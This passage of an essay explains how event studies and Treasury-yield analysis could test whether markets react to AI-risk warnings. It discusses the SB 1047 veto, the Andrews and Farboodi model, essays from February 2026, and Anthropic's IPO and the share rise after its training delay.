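Here R is the share's return on the day and M is the return on the whole market. The researchers use data from earlier months to estimate a and b, which describe how the share normally moves with the market. AR, the abnormal return, is the part of R that this normal pattern does not explain. Suppose a chip company's shares usually rise 1.5 percent when the market rises 1 percent. If the market rises 2 percent on the day of a warning, the expected rise in the shares is 3 percent. If they rise 4 percent, the abnormal return is 1 percent.

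The choice of event matters most. Mythos is a bad choice because the warning and the product arrived together. Coxon's resignation is better, since no new model came with it. To test the capture accusation, researchers need an event that made a rule more or less likely, such as a vote or a veto, and need to compare different groups of firms.

| Event | If the hype accusation is right | If the capture accusation is right | If dismissal serves firms |
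|---|---|---|---|
| A warning with no product news | Frontier developers rise | Frontier developers rise only if a rule they want becomes more likely | Firms that oppose rules fall if a rule becomes more likely |
| Legislators pass a binding safety law | Frontier developers fall | Frontier developers rise, and open-weight developers fall | Firms that opposed the law fall |

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 should have had the opposite effects on share prices to a new law, but those effects may have been too small to detect, because prices respond only to surprises. Suppose the law would have cut a company's value by 2 percent, and investors already thought a veto was 70 percent likely. Before the decision, the shares would be only 0.6 percent lower than without the bill. The veto would raise them by about that much, which is very hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's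 movement.

Private ownership is a bigger obstacle. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time of the veto, the Mythos announcement or Coxon's resignation. Investors in a private company agree on a price when the company holds a funding round, which may be months after a warning. OpenAI also lets its staff sell shares from time to time, and more than 600 people made $6.6 billion in one sale, but the company decides when these sales happen.

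Shares in Anthropic's large investors, such as Google and Amazon, trade every day, but those companies' other businesses hide the effect of a warning on Anthropic's value. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owned a tenth of Anthropic, and a warning raised Anthropic's value from $1 trillion to $1.05 trillion. The company would gain $5 billion, less than 0.2 percent of its own value.

### Treasury yields and the price of doom

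The published studies closest to this design look at new models instead of warnings. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, avoided the problem of private ownership by studying US government bonds. In their reasoning, anyone who expects AI to transform the economy, or to end it, should change how much they save, and this should affect interest rates throughout the economy. Leaving out uncertainty, their model says roughly that

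r = p + d + c × g

The long-term interest rate depends on people's impatience, the yearly chance that money stops mattering, and expected growth multiplied by a measure of risk aversion. Money would stop mattering if AI killed everyone, so a greater fear of extinction makes people less willing to save, and lenders demand more interest. Money would also stop mattering if AI made everything abundant. Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss", and show that one cannot tell from bond prices which of them investors expect.

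The researchers measured how bond yields changed around major model releases from five laboratories in 2023 and 2024, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. To find out whether the changes were unusual, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. Yields on many bonds fell by about 0.12 percentage points on average after the releases. For Treasury bonds of ten years or longer, the random dates produced an average change that large only 2 to 3 percent of the time.

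On this evidence, new models did not make investors more afraid of extinction, unless expectations of growth fell by even more. In the economic model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.21 percentage points, lowered their expectations of growth, or did some of both. But the study covered only about 15 releases, and the market movements were unusual only in their consistent direction, not their size. The test also assumes that companies release models on roughly random dates. Andrews and Farboodi checked that central-bank meetings, inflation figures and technology companies' earnings reports did not explain the result.

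Their method would work well for studying warnings. Researchers could list warnings that came without product news and compare yields around those dates with yields around random dates, starting some days before each warning. Yields began to fall steeply about three days before a model's release, probably because some people had already seen the model. For Mythos, researchers would have to start with the March leak, since some of the news had been public for at least a week by 7 April.

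*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses an event study to compare firms whose shares tend to move with AI stocks to firms whose shares do not. It finds that the gap in their returns is larger around major model releases. This again shows that investors care about what the products can do.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closer to warnings by using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI and risk from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted the recurring topics into seven kinds of risk and tested whether shares sensitive to each kind earned different returns. Only the category labelled "misinformation" had a reliable effect, of about half a percent a month. Coverage in that category peaked mostly on news about policy, such as the EU's AI Act and American executive orders, so investors were probably responding to how clear the rules were. None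 of the topics fell into the category for unsafe or failing AI systems, so Shen could not test whether such news affects prices.

### The essays of February 2026

Investors sometimes sell shares because of a frightening essay. In February 2026 a 7,000-word memo described a hypothetical future in which companies rush to replace their workers with AI. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* reports that the memo caused markets to fall sharply, and that four companies it mentioned, DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard, fell by 4 percent or more. IBM fell 13 percent that week after a separate announcement by Anthropic about updating old computer code.

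The firms that lost were established companies whose business AI might take over, and none of them was a frontier developer. This fits the hypothesis in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) that announcements of new AI abilities move firms' shares according to how far AI could replace what the firms sell or reduce their costs. If investors pulled money out of payment companies because they expected AI to take those companies' revenue, some of that money might have gone to AI developers, which would support the hype accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so any gain to them did not appear in a share price.

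The memo is also an odd advertisement for companies that sell AI tools, because in its scenario those tools quickly become cheap and interchangeable, which would hurt the sellers. And it is about jobs and profits, not human extinction.

### A jump in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 after selling a record $81.3 billion in shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company was then worth more than $1.3 trillion, though people had earlier expected $2 trillion. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the extinction warning in the prospectus. The warning had been public for more than three weeks, so buyers already knew about it when the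 company set the offer price.

The first direct test came on 30 November, when Amodei published his proposals for legislation and announced the six-week training delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. With the company valued at $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of about $90 billion, more than 200 times the $400 million in lost revenue estimated earlier for a delay of this kind. If the announcement caused the rise and the rise lasted, the delay left shareholders much better off and was a much weaker sign of sacrifice than it seemed. However, Amodei could not have been sure of this beforehand.

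There are other explanations for the jump. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, though some experts thought the rumours exaggerated. Lotz (2026) reported Amodei's plans in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* shortly before trading began that Monday, so the opening price was the first to reflect both the rumours and the essay. The shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to establish how much they normally move.

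Other companies' share prices could help distinguish between the explanations. If investors expected Amodei's proposals to preserve Anthropic's lead, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, should have fallen relative to the market that morning. If they expected a cartel of American laboratories, Alphabet should have risen too. If they were excited about the encryption rumours, shares in companies that sell encryption should have moved the most.
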